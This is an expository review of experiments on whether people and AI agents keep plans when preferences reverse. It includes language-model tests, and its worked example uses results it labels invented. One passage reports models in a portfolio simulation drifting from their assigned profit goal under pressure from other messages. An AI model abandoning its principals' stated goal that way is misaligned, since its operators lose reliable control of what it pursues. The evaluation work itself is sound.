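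In a problem with a 70% chance of Left followed by a 60% chance of Left, one participant put €32 on Left and then, after chance moved Left, put €27 of the €32 on Left again, which is 84% of the remaining money. With the best parameters for each model, the resolute model predicts 78%, and the others predict 65% or 66%. Over all the problems, the log-likelihood is −91.7 for the resolute model and −118.4 for the naive model, the next best. This participant's choices are roughly 400 billion times as probable under the resolute model as under the naive one. The naive model fits them by treating much more of the behaviour as noise, so its estimate of $s$ is 27 instead of 73.

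The 71 participants, at LUISS University in Rome, had to wait 45 seconds before confirming each first division and 15 seconds before confirming each second one. At the end, a random draw selected one of the 27 problems, and each participant received what he or she had won in it. The resolute type fitted best for 39 people (55%), the sophisticated type for 16 (23%), the naive type for 9 (13%) and the myopic type for 7 (10%). (The paper's conclusion swaps the naive and myopic shares, but its results section gives these numbers.)

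Many of these differences in fit were small. For 35 participants, no type fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. Of the 36 participants for whom one type did, 22 were resolute. Hey and Panaccione also looked separately at the 35 participants whose estimated $\gamma$ differed significantly from 1, the value at which their model becomes expected utility. Of these, 24 were resolute, 7 sophisticated, 2 naive and 2 myopic.

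To check the method, they simulated 100 people of each type with $r = 2$, $\gamma = 0.8$ and $s = 75$. The program correctly identified every resolute and naive person and 97 of the sophisticated people. It misclassified 30 of the myopic people, 12 of them as resolute. These are good results, but the simulated people followed the assumed preferences and error model exactly, so the check does not test how accurate the method is for real people who do not.

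The utility function implies that someone who re-optimises divides €10 in the same proportions as €40. A person who takes more risk with smaller sums would put a larger share on the likelier side in the second round, and the program might wrongly attribute this to an earlier plan. The model also fits someone who simply divides money in proportion to the stated chances. She behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with $r = 1$, whether or not she has thought about the second round.

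Hey and Panaccione did not ask for plans, and they were surprised to find so many resolute people. They thought the software had, if anything, discouraged resolute choice, because it presented each problem one step at a time and did not display the overall probabilities of the four final outcomes.

### When people don't know the probabilities

Ambiguity is risk without known probabilities. It can reverse preferences because a person may consider a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one. The ambiguity experiments described here use a model in which such a person gives weight $\alpha$ to the lowest expected utility in the range and $1-\alpha$ to the highest. New information can change which probabilities are the worst and best cases for the remaining options, and so change how the person ranks those options.

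In Georgalos's experiment, a transparent machine kept 4 blue, 6 red and 10 yellow balls in constant motion, so that participants could estimate the proportions of colours but not count the balls. In each of 60 questions, participants divided tokens among the three colours, which paid at different rates. They then learned that one colour had not come up, lost the tokens on it, and could divide the remaining tokens again between the other two. The 58 participants earned £14.16 on average, based on one randomly chosen question.

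Here the first division contains a plan for the second. If a person puts 20 tokens on each colour and learns that the ball is not blue, keeping to the plan means leaving 20 on red and 20 on yellow. Georgalos plotted the two divisions against each other and found many departures from this pattern, which are visible without fitting any type to the data. Leaving the tokens alone is harder to interpret, because both resolute people and expected-utility maximisers do it, and only the amounts in the first division can distinguish them.

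The 2016 version classified 53% of participants as expected-utility maximisers, using a statistical test at the 1% level. Of the others, 52% were sophisticated, 26% naive and 22% resolute. The share of expected-utility maximisers depended heavily on the criterion, because the other types have two extra parameters and so can fit almost any data slightly better. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, selects another type if its log-likelihood is more than 2 higher, and this left only 28% of participants as expected-utility maximisers. The significance test requires an improvement of about 3.0 at the 5% level, which raised the share to 47%, and about 4.6 at the 1% level, which raised it to 53%.

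The study was published in a journal as Georgalos (2021), and the accepted manuscript, Georgalos (2020), describes the results differently from the 2016 version. The 2016 abstract stated that the data could not reject expected utility with standard updating of beliefs for half the participants, while the 2020 abstract states that they reject standard updating for more than half. The 2016 figures would support either wording, depending on the significance level. In both versions, most participants who are not neutral towards ambiguity are sophisticated and a few are naive, but the description of the resolute group changed from "few" to "very few".

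*Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (Caferra, Hey and colleagues, 2023) added ambiguity to Hey and Panaccione's two rounds of division. Participants saw boxes of flickering coloured squares and had to judge from the mix of colours how likely each move was. The 116 participants, all economics students at the University of Bari, each faced 35 problems. Half were paid €0.50 per token in one randomly chosen problem, about €7 on average, while the other half made the same decisions without payment.

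In a working paper, Caferra and colleagues classified 33 of the 58 paid participants as expected-utility maximisers, 21 as resolute, 3 as myopic and 1 as sophisticated. In the unpaid session, the corresponding numbers were 39, 14, 5 and 0. They conclude that payment made people more attentive to ambiguity, and report a p-value of 0.008 for the shift from expected utility to resolute choice. However, a standard test comparing the 21 resolute people with the 14 in the unpaid session, each out of 58, gives a p-value of about 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

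A larger problem is that some of the fits look unreliable. The resolute type includes expected utility as a special case, so its best fit should be at least about as good. But one paid participant has a log-likelihood of −153 as an expected-utility maximiser and −420 as a resolute person. For 18 of the 58 paid participants, the table lists the same four parameter values for the resolute type, as if the search had never moved from its starting point. For another participant, the resolute log-likelihood is better by 52, although the estimated range of probabilities is so narrow that the two types should make almost identical predictions. The working paper's count of resolute people is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

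The very small number of people classified as sophisticated may also result from the method. The estimates imply that someone facing a 60% chance treats it as lying between 57% and 63% at most. With so little ambiguity, sophisticated behaviour is nearly the same as maximising expected utility, and the method selects the expected-utility type because it has fewer parameters.

### Why the shares disagree

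The table compares only participants whose behaviour departed from expected utility, by each study's own criterion.

| Study | Number of people | Resolute | Naive | Sophisticated | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito | 28 | 43% | 54% | 4% | Not fitted |
| Hey and Panaccione | 35 | 69% | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| Georgalos, 2016 version | 27 | 22% | 26% | 52% | Not fitted |
| Caferra and colleagues, paid session | 25 | 84% | Not fitted | 4% | 12% |

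Some of the disagreement comes from the types that each study allowed. Caferra and colleagues describe their myopic type as someone who always chooses what looks best at the present moment. That description also fits a naive person, but their formula assumes that the myopic person treats each stage as the last. A naive participant who considered the second round when making the first division therefore matched no naive type, and the program classified her as another type. Hey and Panaccione had no separate category for expected-utility maximisers, so their total of 39 resolute people may include some whose preferences never reverse. Excluding the doubtful cases raises the resolute share from 55% to 69%, so it does not bring the studies' results closer.

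The preference model determines what counts as a reversal. The risk studies attribute reversals to how people weight known probabilities, and the ambiguity studies attribute them to the range of probabilities people consider possible. Someone could keep her plans in one setting and revise them in the other, so Hey and Panaccione's results and Georgalos's might both be correct. Georgalos notes that the two studies contradict each other but can't be compared directly because they use different tasks.

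Assumptions about errors affect how much each decision counts. In Hey and Panaccione's model, the expected error shrinks to zero as the predicted share approaches 0 or 1, so a single odd division can count heavily against a type that makes an extreme prediction. Hey and Lotito assume that a person's bids and choices are equally precise. If people bid more erratically than they choose, the program may underestimate the precision of their choices and give too little weight to the later ones, which are the main evidence for telling naive people from resolute ones.

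Stating a plan could also commit people to it. If so, experiments that ask for plans would overestimate how many people keep them, and the mismatches in Busemeyer and colleagues' experiment would be more striking. Georgalos's participants never had to describe a plan, but they did enter one when they first divided their tokens. This might have encouraged some of them to leave their tokens alone, and the analysis would then classify many of them as expected-utility maximisers instead of resolute people. None of these classification studies compared people who had stated a plan with people who had not on the same problems, so the size of this effect is unknown.

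## Pushing an agent off course: tests of persistence towards a goal

The lottery experiments can only classify people whose preferences reverse, but a second kind of test needs no reversal. The experimenter lets an agent set off towards one goal, disturbs it so that another goal becomes better, and sees whether it keeps heading for the first. If the goals are places on a map, the experimenter can tell which is better by counting steps.

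### A drift on the way to a restaurant

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had people steer a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants. The restaurants were equally good and equally far from the start, between 8 and 12 steps away. They asked people to reach either one quickly and in as few steps as possible, offered a bonus for doing so, and said nothing about intentions or commitment. Sticking with one restaurant could therefore never help and could add steps.

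Fifty students each played ten rounds. They knew that every move had a 10% chance of drift, which would put the character on a different neighbouring square. In the first nine rounds the drifts were random. In the tenth, after the first move that took the character towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed it one square in the opposite direction. This left the restaurant the person had just headed for two steps farther away than the other.

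Of the 50 people, 35 still went to their original restaurant. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody reported anything unusual about the last round. Cheng and colleagues also ran the test 50 times on a computed agent, which went to the nearer restaurant every time.

Some of the random drifts had similar effects. In 41 rounds, a drift left the two restaurants equally far away, and people kept to the original one in 30 (73%), while the computed agent did so in 26 of its 52 such rounds. In another 14 rounds, a drift left the original restaurant farther away, and people still went there in 12, while the computed agent did so in none of its 10. The ties are weaker evidence, because even an agent that re-optimises at every step may keep to the original restaurant when both are equally far away.

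Each person encountered the planted drift only once, so the 70% could mean either that 70% of people always persist or that everyone persists 70% of the time.

People also persisted more often if they had taken longer to show which restaurant they were heading for, and each extra step before that move raised the odds of persisting by 22%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that longer deliberation strengthens commitment. But the link may come partly from the layout, because this analysis covers all ten rounds, and someone who shows their choice late has fewer steps left in which a random drift could make the other restaurant nearer.

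### Why the computed agent never persisted

The comparison agent was a program that was given the map, the rewards and the odds of a drift, and calculated the value of every move from every square instead of learning it. It then picked moves at random, favouring those with higher values. The researchers took the amount of randomness from earlier work.

A policy like this depends only on the present square. Once a drift has put the character nearer the second restaurant, the agent heads there, whatever it was doing before. The result of 0 out of 50 therefore follows almost entirely from how the researchers built the agent, and they describe these runs as a check on their design. We can't infer from them what training would produce. A recurrent network, for example, might store its first destination and keep heading there if doing so reduced its reward only slightly during training.

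If only the number of steps matters, the 35 people who persisted do not fit the definition of a resolute agent either. They knew about the drifts, so the best plan at the start would have been to go to the left-hand restaurant unless a drift made the other one nearer, and in that case to go there instead. A resolute agent with that plan would turn round after such a drift. Naive and sophisticated agents would too, because nothing in this task reverses their preferences.

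The people who carried on may have formed a cruder plan, such as "go to the left-hand restaurant", and kept to it even where a complete plan would have required them to turn. Or they may have cared about something besides the number of steps. An agent that turns round after a push may also be keeping to its plan. Persistence is therefore evidence of attachment to a goal, but it is evidence of plan-keeping only if the tester knows what the plan prescribed after a disturbance.

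### Closing off an option, and choosing the next goal early

Cheng and colleagues next added walls, which created a crossroads with two equally short routes. One route led to a single restaurant, while the other kept both within reach. The computed agent had no preference between them. The 20 people in this experiment did, once they had been moving for a while:

| Steps before the crossroads | People's choice of the route to a single restaurant |
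|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 80% |

The first two figures do not differ significantly from 50%. In an online repetition with 31 people, the share was 64% after four steps but only 34% when the crossroads came at the start, so people who had just started preferred to keep both restaurants open. Another 30 people saw the same walls with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both routes stayed open. They chose the same route 48% of the time after four steps and 45% at the start, no different from chance. People were evidently responding to where the routes led, not to the shape of the walls.

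Cheng and colleagues call this self-binding. It resembles signing the gym contract, but here the binding is free, and an agent whose preferences never reverse doesn't need it. People might still choose the closed route if they expected changing their minds to take effort, or found it easier to think about one restaurant than two.

The last round of the first walled experiment repeated the planted drift in a milder form, pushing people back to a point equally far from both restaurants. Of the 20 people, 19 still went to their original choice, while the computed agent did so in 11 of 20 runs. As with the earlier ties, keeping the original choice did not make the route longer than switching.

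In the final experiment, 20 people collected dots from a grid that always held two of them. Whenever someone reached a dot, it vanished and a new one appeared. If people choose their next goal before they reach the current one, they should favour the old dot, since the new one was not there when they chose. When the two dots were equally far away, people went for the old one about 57% of the time. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average compared with 405 for the new dot. When one dot was five steps farther away than the other, people still chose it 17% of the time if it was the old dot, but only 4% of the time if it was the new one.

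Cheng and colleagues call this a temporal leap. It is small, because on the curve they fitted, people were equally likely to choose either dot when the old one was only about 0.8 steps farther away. The old dot had also been on the screen longer, so people may have favoured it only because they had already noticed where it was.

### Bratman's theory of intention and its rivals

The experiments grew out of a theory that Michael Bratman set out in 1987. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, an intention is a different state of mind from a desire. Somebody can want two incompatible things but cannot rationally intend both. Forming an intention settles what to do, and the intention then resists reconsideration, though new information or weakness of will can still overturn it.

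In Bratman's theory, such resistance is useful for two reasons. It saves thought, because people with limited time and attention do not have to work out what to do from scratch at every moment. It also makes people predictable, both to others and to themselves. Someone who has settled on flying to Paris for the next Olympics can already plan a visit to the Louvre, even with no plans for next week.

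The theory predicts that people will persist after a drift, but so do several simpler explanations. One is that changing goals takes mental effort. If that effort feels worse than two extra steps, a person who re-optimises and counts the effort will carry on to the original restaurant. Like the gym-goer who hates waste, she gives no weight to her earlier plan as such. If switching always took the same effort, it would be hard to explain why most people accepted two extra steps in the restaurant game while the old dot was worth less than one. But people had already begun to move towards the restaurant and not towards the dot, so the effort of switching may have differed.

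Another explanation is that replanning takes effort. Abandoning a goal means working out a new route, which can take a lot of thought on a complicated map. On an open grid it takes hardly any, and Cheng and colleagues accept that this counts against the explanation. They also cite an experiment by Chu and Schulz, who asked adults and children aged four to six to choose between two simple good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. Most kept to their first choice even after it became the one that took more effort. That task involved almost no replanning, though people might still have disliked switching. Cheng and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by varying how hard replanning was.

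The effort of planning also does not easily explain why people prefer the open route at the start. If one restaurant is easier to think about than two, people should prefer the closed route from the first step.

Cheng and colleagues do not consider whether inattention could explain the persistence. Someone repeatedly pressing the left arrow may keep pressing it after a drift without checking which restaurant is now nearer. This would account for the last round of the first experiment and the slower start towards new dots, but not for the choices at the crossroads, because people had to notice where each route led to prefer one. Showing the distance to both restaurants after every drift would test whether people persist when they know how much farther they will have to travel.

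Two later studies bear on these explanations. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues had people play the drift game alone in a private room, beside an optimal computer-controlled player, beside another person, or with somebody sitting behind them reading a book. People persisted more in all three kinds of company than alone. Those who shared the grid with another player also tended to avoid that player's restaurant, although the researchers had told them they didn't have to. They also took longer to reveal their own choice, a delay that did not occur with the person reading a book.

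People persisted more when others were present, as one would expect if they persist partly to make themselves predictable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because company can also distract people, making them less likely to notice that a drift has changed the distances. A study of children counts against the distraction explanation. Cheng and colleagues report that six-year-olds stuck to a goal they had chosen in advance when a better one appeared, while five-year-olds did not. Children with better control of their attention stuck to it more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if persistence came from inattention.

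### When it pays not to reconsider

How much thought an agent saves by persisting depends on how often its situation changes. Suppose an agent has to walk ten steps to a target that may vanish on the way. Stopping halfway to check takes as long as one step, and if the target has gone, the check saves the last five steps. Checking saves time on average only if the chance that the target has gone is more than one in five.

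Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this trade-off by simulation in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. Their agents scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared on a grid. The researchers varied how fast the grid changed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan an agent carried out before it reconsidered. When the grid changed slowly, agents that seldom reconsidered did better, because the others lost time on planning that rarely changed anything. When the grid changed fast and planning took little time, frequent reconsideration could do better, because it stopped agents from walking to holes that no longer existed.

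By this standard, the people in the restaurant game had little reason to check. They played 450 rounds with random drifts, and their original restaurant ended up farther away than the other in only 14 of them. Someone who carried on after every drift without comparing distances would have lost steps in about 3% of rounds. After nine of these rounds, a person could ignore the tenth drift because of a sensible rule about when to think, without being attached to the restaurant.

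Unlike a resolute agent, an agent that seldom reconsiders gives its old plan no weight when it does reconsider. Until then, it follows that plan, so a test that pushes it off course and records only the next few steps may wrongly classify it as resolute. A tester can distinguish the two by leaving the disturbance in place for longer or by prompting the agent to reconsider.

### A fishing game for people and language models

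In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave language models a test of persistence that Holton and colleagues had designed for people. The player has 300 rounds to fill as many fishing nets as possible. Each round offers different amounts of crab, octopus and fish, and the player must choose one of the three. A net holds only one kind of animal, so switching from crab to octopus means losing all the crab collected so far. The amounts change gradually from round to round and sometimes jump, so it is often better to start again with another animal.

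Suppose a net with room for 33 holds 20 crabs, and each round the player is offered 2 crabs or 9 octopuses. If the offers stay the same, filling the rest of the net with crabs takes seven more rounds, while throwing the crabs away and filling it with octopuses takes four. A player who always chooses the best plan from now on would switch. The same player would keep the crabs if the offer were only 4 octopuses, because filling the net would then take nine rounds. The crabs already in the net reduce the number still needed, so persisting because of them is often right. The test is whether a player persists even when switching would be faster.

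To measure this, the researchers use a program that searches through possible future choices and estimates how much the player would gain by abandoning the current animal. They then find the gain at which the player is equally likely to abandon it or continue, which they call the indifference point. This is 0 for an optimal player, positive for one that persists too long, and negative for one that gives up too soon.

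Molinaro and colleagues ran each of five models 40 times and compared them with the healthy people in the original experiment. The table gives averages, with the standard deviation of the indifference point in brackets.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 (1.63) | 38.6 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 (0.88) | 36.7 | 94% |
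| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 (0.53) | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 (0.86) | 34.1 | 90% |
| Centaur | −1.68 (0.65) | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Not given | Too few switches to calculate |

People, GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen all persist too long on average. The indifference points of Gemini and Qwen do not differ significantly from those of people, while GPT-5 persists significantly longer. Persisting too long does little harm in this game, as GPT-5 filled only about two fewer nets than people. Qwen filled fewer still, even though its indifference point was closer to the optimum, because it more often switched to the wrong animal. The number of nets filled is therefore a poor measure of persistence.

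Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, gave up too soon. Its score may reflect erratic choices more than willingness to abandon a goal. A player choosing at random would switch in two rounds out of three, regardless of what was in its net, and would also seem to give up too soon. Centaur often failed to name one of the available options, so the researchers had to ask it again.

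Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each of those. The order of the offers changed every round, so it cannot have been choosing whichever came first. Its behaviour in the same paper's main task suggests that it tends to repeat a choice even when the choice isn't working. In that task, a player picks one of six potions to brew each round and tries to guess the recipe. Claude picked the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, although it got the recipe right in only 7% of rounds. GPT-5 repeated its choice just as often, but it had found something that worked, as it got the recipe right in 87% of rounds.

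A model may repeat a choice simply because that choice appears many times in its prompt. In the fishing game, the prompt listed the animal the model had picked in every earlier round, so a language model that continues the pattern will look committed to crab. In the potion game, Molinaro and colleagues cut the visible history to as few as 12 rounds and saw little change in which goals the models chose, but a model could still be continuing a pattern of 12 identical choices. A same-state comparison would help. The tester could start a model with 20 crabs already in the net and no record of earlier choices, and see whether it still sticks with crab.

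Molinaro and colleagues also tested a later model, GPT-5.4, on the potion game, which it played through a web browser as a person would. It repeated its previous choice 84% of the time and brewed the right potion in 27% of rounds. They did not run it on the fishing game, so the indifference points describe only the older models in the table, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort. Gemini may resemble people simply because it saw Holton and colleagues' public data in training.

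### Waiting for a second marshmallow

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) studies temptation using a task in which it is always better to carry on, unlike the fishing game, where it is sometimes better to give up. The task is adapted from the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a language-model agent could claim one marshmallow, which ended the run, or wait. If it waited through all 20 steps, it got two.

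The study covers 84,540 runs of eight models, most of them small or several years old, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers varied the agent's assigned age in the prompt, how much it was supposed to crave marshmallows, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether questioning itself before deciding was required or optional.

The researchers analysed the results with survival curves, which show the share of runs still waiting after each step. If 62 of 1,000 agents claim at the first step and 7 at the second, the curve falls to 93.8% and then to 93.1%. A single completion rate would not distinguish models that claim at once from those that claim near the end. Across all the models, about 6% of runs ended at the first step and about 82% lasted to the end. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to claim early, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had bursts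 of claims at the beginning and in the last few steps. GPT-4o-mini hardly ever claimed, accounting for 15 of the 13,780 claims that the researchers classified by stated reason, against 4,545 for Gemini.

Bogdanov and colleagues report an average wait of 16.47 steps and a median claim at about step 17, but these figures cannot both be right if 82% of runs lasted 20 steps. Those runs alone would contribute about 16.5 steps to the average, leaving almost no waiting time for the agents that claimed.

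To find out what affected the curves, the researchers estimated the odds that an agent still waiting would claim at a given step. The persona mattered most. Compared with an agent playing an adult, the odds were 8.65 times as high for one playing a child and 5.6 times as high for one playing a senior. If an adult persona had a 1% chance of claiming at some step, a child persona would have a chance of about 8%. A prompt that described a craving roughly quadrupled the odds compared with one that mentioned no appetite. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents' choices made no detectable difference.

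When the researchers removed the personas, nearly every agent waited to the end. An agent that claims early while playing a hungry child may therefore be following its role instructions rather than abandoning a plan to wait.

Waiting does not show that an agent keeps plans, either. Under the stated rewards, waiting is best at every step, so an agent that re-optimises each time also waits. Ordinary discounting does not produce a preference reversal in this task, because an agent that would rather have two marshmallows in 20 steps than one now has even more reason to wait when only five steps remain. Late claims must therefore have another cause, possibly chance, since the models' output was partly random. After the first step, a chance of about 0.7% of claiming at each further step would be enough to produce the overall number of claims.

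Being able to see other agents affected the reasons that agents wrote before claiming more than it affected how often they claimed. Among agents that could see others, 5% of these reasons referred to what the others were doing, compared with none among isolated agents. Both groups claimed at almost the same rate.

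## How to test a learned agent, and how this differs from testing a person

The marshmallow runs do not show an agent's type, because waiting was the best choice at every step. To tell the types apart, a tester needs a task in which the agent's preferences reverse, and must observe the same later choice after different histories. A tester can do this with a learned agent by restarting it and erasing its memory, but experimenters cannot do either to a person, so they have to infer her type from fitted models.

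As of October 2026, no published study appears to have sorted trained agents into all four types. Evans and colleagues inferred naive and sophisticated planning from behaviour, but they were modelling people. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts come closest in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). They had language models play three games in which individual and group interests conflict. They used the choices to estimate how much each model discounts later rewards, how often it looks only one step ahead, and how strongly it tends to repeat its last action.

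A model that nearly always looks one step ahead would count as myopic. The method cannot separate the other types, because its exponential discounting produces no reversal. It also assumes a naive forecast instead of testing for one, because its formula values each action as if the agent will choose optimally afterwards, even if the same estimates imply that the agent will often look only one step ahead.

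### Finding a preference reversal

The earlier lottery suits a language-model agent because the whole task fits into one session. The agent has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between 3,000 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and otherwise gets nothing. The tester first runs two one-shot versions, each in a fresh session. In one, the agent makes a binding choice before the draw, and in the other, it chooses between the same two options with no draw beforehand. If it gambles in the first version and takes the certain 3,000 in the second, its preferences reverse.

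The version with the draw has to describe both stages, not only the overall odds, because an agent that evaluates the later choice first may show no reversal in the full task.

Asking each question in a separate session stops a model from making its answers agree. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a standard question about delay, in which a model chooses between \$100 in 30 days and \$110 in 31 days. The model must answer two scenarios in one reply, and although the prompt includes an instruction to treat them as separate, the model can still see both.

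Mistakes can also look like reversals. For its questions about money now or later, *EconEvals* (2025) repeats each query 20 times and swaps the order of the options in half of the repeats. It also tests competence by stating an interest rate and checking whether the model chooses accordingly. A similar check here would tell the agent to maximise its expected points, in which case it should gamble in both versions. Such checks are uncommon. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reviews 12 published papers and reports that nearly all experiments on language models leave out questions that test understanding.

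Tests can use delayed rewards instead of risk, but the evidence that delays produce reversals in language models is mixed. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o chose between \$1,000 now and various amounts up to 60 months later, and a hyperbolic curve fitted its choices closely. This suggests a reversal but does not establish one, because every choice included an immediate payment. The tester would also have to move both payments into the future and see whether the choice changes. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found that the models clustered at the low end for present bias. Gemini's median answer gave future money extra weight.

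### How stable language models' risk attitudes are

A reversal is useful only if it is stable enough to measure. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between risky options. They found two groups of models, one of which was reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems before answering. These chose much like an agent that maximises its expected payoff. The correlation with such an agent was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for the leading conversational models.

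Reasoning models also gave nearly the same answers when the researchers swapped the order of the options, described gains as losses or asked for an explanation, while conversational models often changed their answers. Comparing pairs of related open models suggests that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

The test is harder to run on a learned agent than on a person. An agent that maximises expected points gambles both before and after the draw, so its choice does not reverse. A conversational model's choice may reverse, but a change in wording may move it just as much. Reasoning models' choices could also reverse with suitable prizes. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to the three leading reasoning models implies that they give small probabilities slightly too much weight. The researchers advise caution about the exact estimates, so a tester would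 have to try the gambles on the models.

Other studies find that models differ consistently in how cautious they are. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models steer a drone, prioritise patients and invest money, resetting the models' memory between trials. Five of the six kept the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The perfect agreement among the other five is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers calculated it after leaving out Grok 4. Models also varied from task to task in how strongly their decisions responded to a rise in perceived risk.

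In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models each play 30 sessions of 100 poker hands against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 voluntarily entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered between 18% and 23%. When they played against a mixture of models instead, four showed no significant change, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more cautious. Raising the cost of each hand made most models play fewer hands but hardly affected Gemini. These rates do not measure risk attitude alone, because entering a hand also depends on how well a player judges its cards.

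None of these studies looked for a preference reversal, which depends on two particular choices rather than on how cautious a model is in general. A model could be the most cautious of the six in every task and never reverse. Results from one format also may not carry over to another. Abels and colleagues gave their models 15 standard preference tests as well as the games, and the test results did not consistently predict the models' behaviour in the games. The one-shot versions should therefore use the same story, prizes and format as the full task.

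### Four ways to reach the same choice

In the full task, the agent has a decision to make before the draw. It can enter, or it can swap the whole arrangement for a 20% chance of 1,000 points. The swap is so poor that only a myopic agent should take it, because it counts the swap as a reward now and sees no immediate reward in entering. If the agent enters and wins the draw, it chooses between the 3,000 and the gamble. The tester observes this later choice in four conditions:

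- Own path: the agent enters, wins the draw and reaches the choice with its memory intact.
- Fresh start: a new episode begins at the choice, with nothing before it.
- Memory erased: the agent reaches the choice by its own path, but the tester removes its memory of the earlier steps.
- Another run's history: the agent faces the choice with a record of earlier steps that a different run produced.

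The basic same-state comparison, between the agent's own path and a fresh start, shows whether history affects the choice. The other two conditions help locate the effect.

To erase a recurrent network's memory, the tester resets its memory state to its value at the start of an episode. For a language model, the tester deletes the earlier text but keeps the files, account balances and step counters as they were. If the game has none of these, erasing the memory gives the model the same input as a fresh start, so the results of the two conditions can differ only by chance. The tester should run the erased-memory condition both with and without the full rules, because a resolute agent that can still read the rules could work out again which plan was best before the draw.

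Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used a similar kind of erasure. They asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it advice that supposedly came from another model, and let it answer again. In some runs the model's first answer stayed visible, and in others the letters "xx" replaced it. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first one was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden.

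In some runs, the model got no advice and couldn't see its first answer, so any change came from randomness or the altered prompt. When the model got no advice but could see its first answer, it never changed that answer. These questions involve no preference reversal, so the model may have treated its earlier answer as evidence about the latitude rather than as a commitment.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the condition with another run's history. Agents managed a simulated share portfolio with instructions to maximise profit, while other messages pressed them to favour low emissions. Most newer models kept to the profit goal for all 30 steps. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from the goal for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1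 and GPT-5-mini returned to maximising profit.

The newer models inherited GPT-4o-mini's shares as well as its messages. In a related experiment, several models invested new money according to the correct goal but kept the unsuitable shares they already held. Starting the newer models with the same shares but none of the messages would show how much of the drift comes from the messages and how much from the portfolio.

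### A worked example

The results in this example are invented. A tester writes 40 versions of the task with different wording and runs each version in all four conditions. At the later choice, the tester makes ten copies of each run and lets every copy choose, which gives 400 choices per condition. In the one-shot versions, the agent has already preferred the gamble before the draw and the 3,000 when there is no draw. In the condition with another run's history, the record contains a plan to take the 3,000.

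| Condition | Share of choices for the gamble (invented) |
|---|---|
| Own path | 70% |
| Another run's history | 45% |
| Memory erased | 30% |
| Fresh start | 20% |

The history effect is the difference between the agent's own path and a fresh start:

$$70 - 20 = 50 \text{ points}.$$

The part that memory carries is the difference between the agent's own path and the same path with its memory erased:

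$$70 - 30 = 40 \text{ points}.$$

The other 10 points must come from something that was not erased, such as a step counter from which the agent can tell it is not at the start.

Replacing the agent's record with one that plans the opposite lowers the rate of gambling from 70% to 45%, so the agent partly follows whatever plan the record contains. But it still gambles more often than with no record. It might be working out what was best before the draw, or it might become bolder after reading about a win. Giving it a record of the win without a plan would help tell these explanations apart.

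Repeating identical inputs shows how large a difference chance can produce. The tester can split the ten copies of each run into two sets of five and calculate the rate for each set. If the two rates never differ by more than 4 points in any condition, the 50-point history effect and the 40-point memory effect are much too large to be chance variation between repeats. The remaining 10 points also exceed that variation, but by less.

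Variation between repeated runs does not include the effect of wording. Suppose the 10-point difference varies across the 40 versions with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the average difference is then $25/\sqrt{40} \approx 4$ points, so the true average could plausibly lie between 2 and 18 points.

The copies also show whether the 70% comes from each run gambling about seven times in ten, or from 28 runs always gambling and 12 never gambling. In the second case, the choice depends entirely on the run, so the 400 choices contain only 40 independent results, and the standard error of the 70% is about 7 points instead of 2. The tester can then read the 12 runs that never gamble to see how their histories differ from the others.

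### Putting a price on commitment

The four conditions do not separate naive agents from sophisticated ones, because both take the 3,000 when they reach the choice. To separate them, the tester raises the prize in the swap, as in the earlier offer of 3,900. With Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, a sophisticated agent accepts a 20% chance of any prize above about 3,345 points, while resolute and naive agents refuse any prize below 4,000. Only the sophisticated and myopic agents accept at 3,600 points, and only the myopic agent accepts at 1,000.

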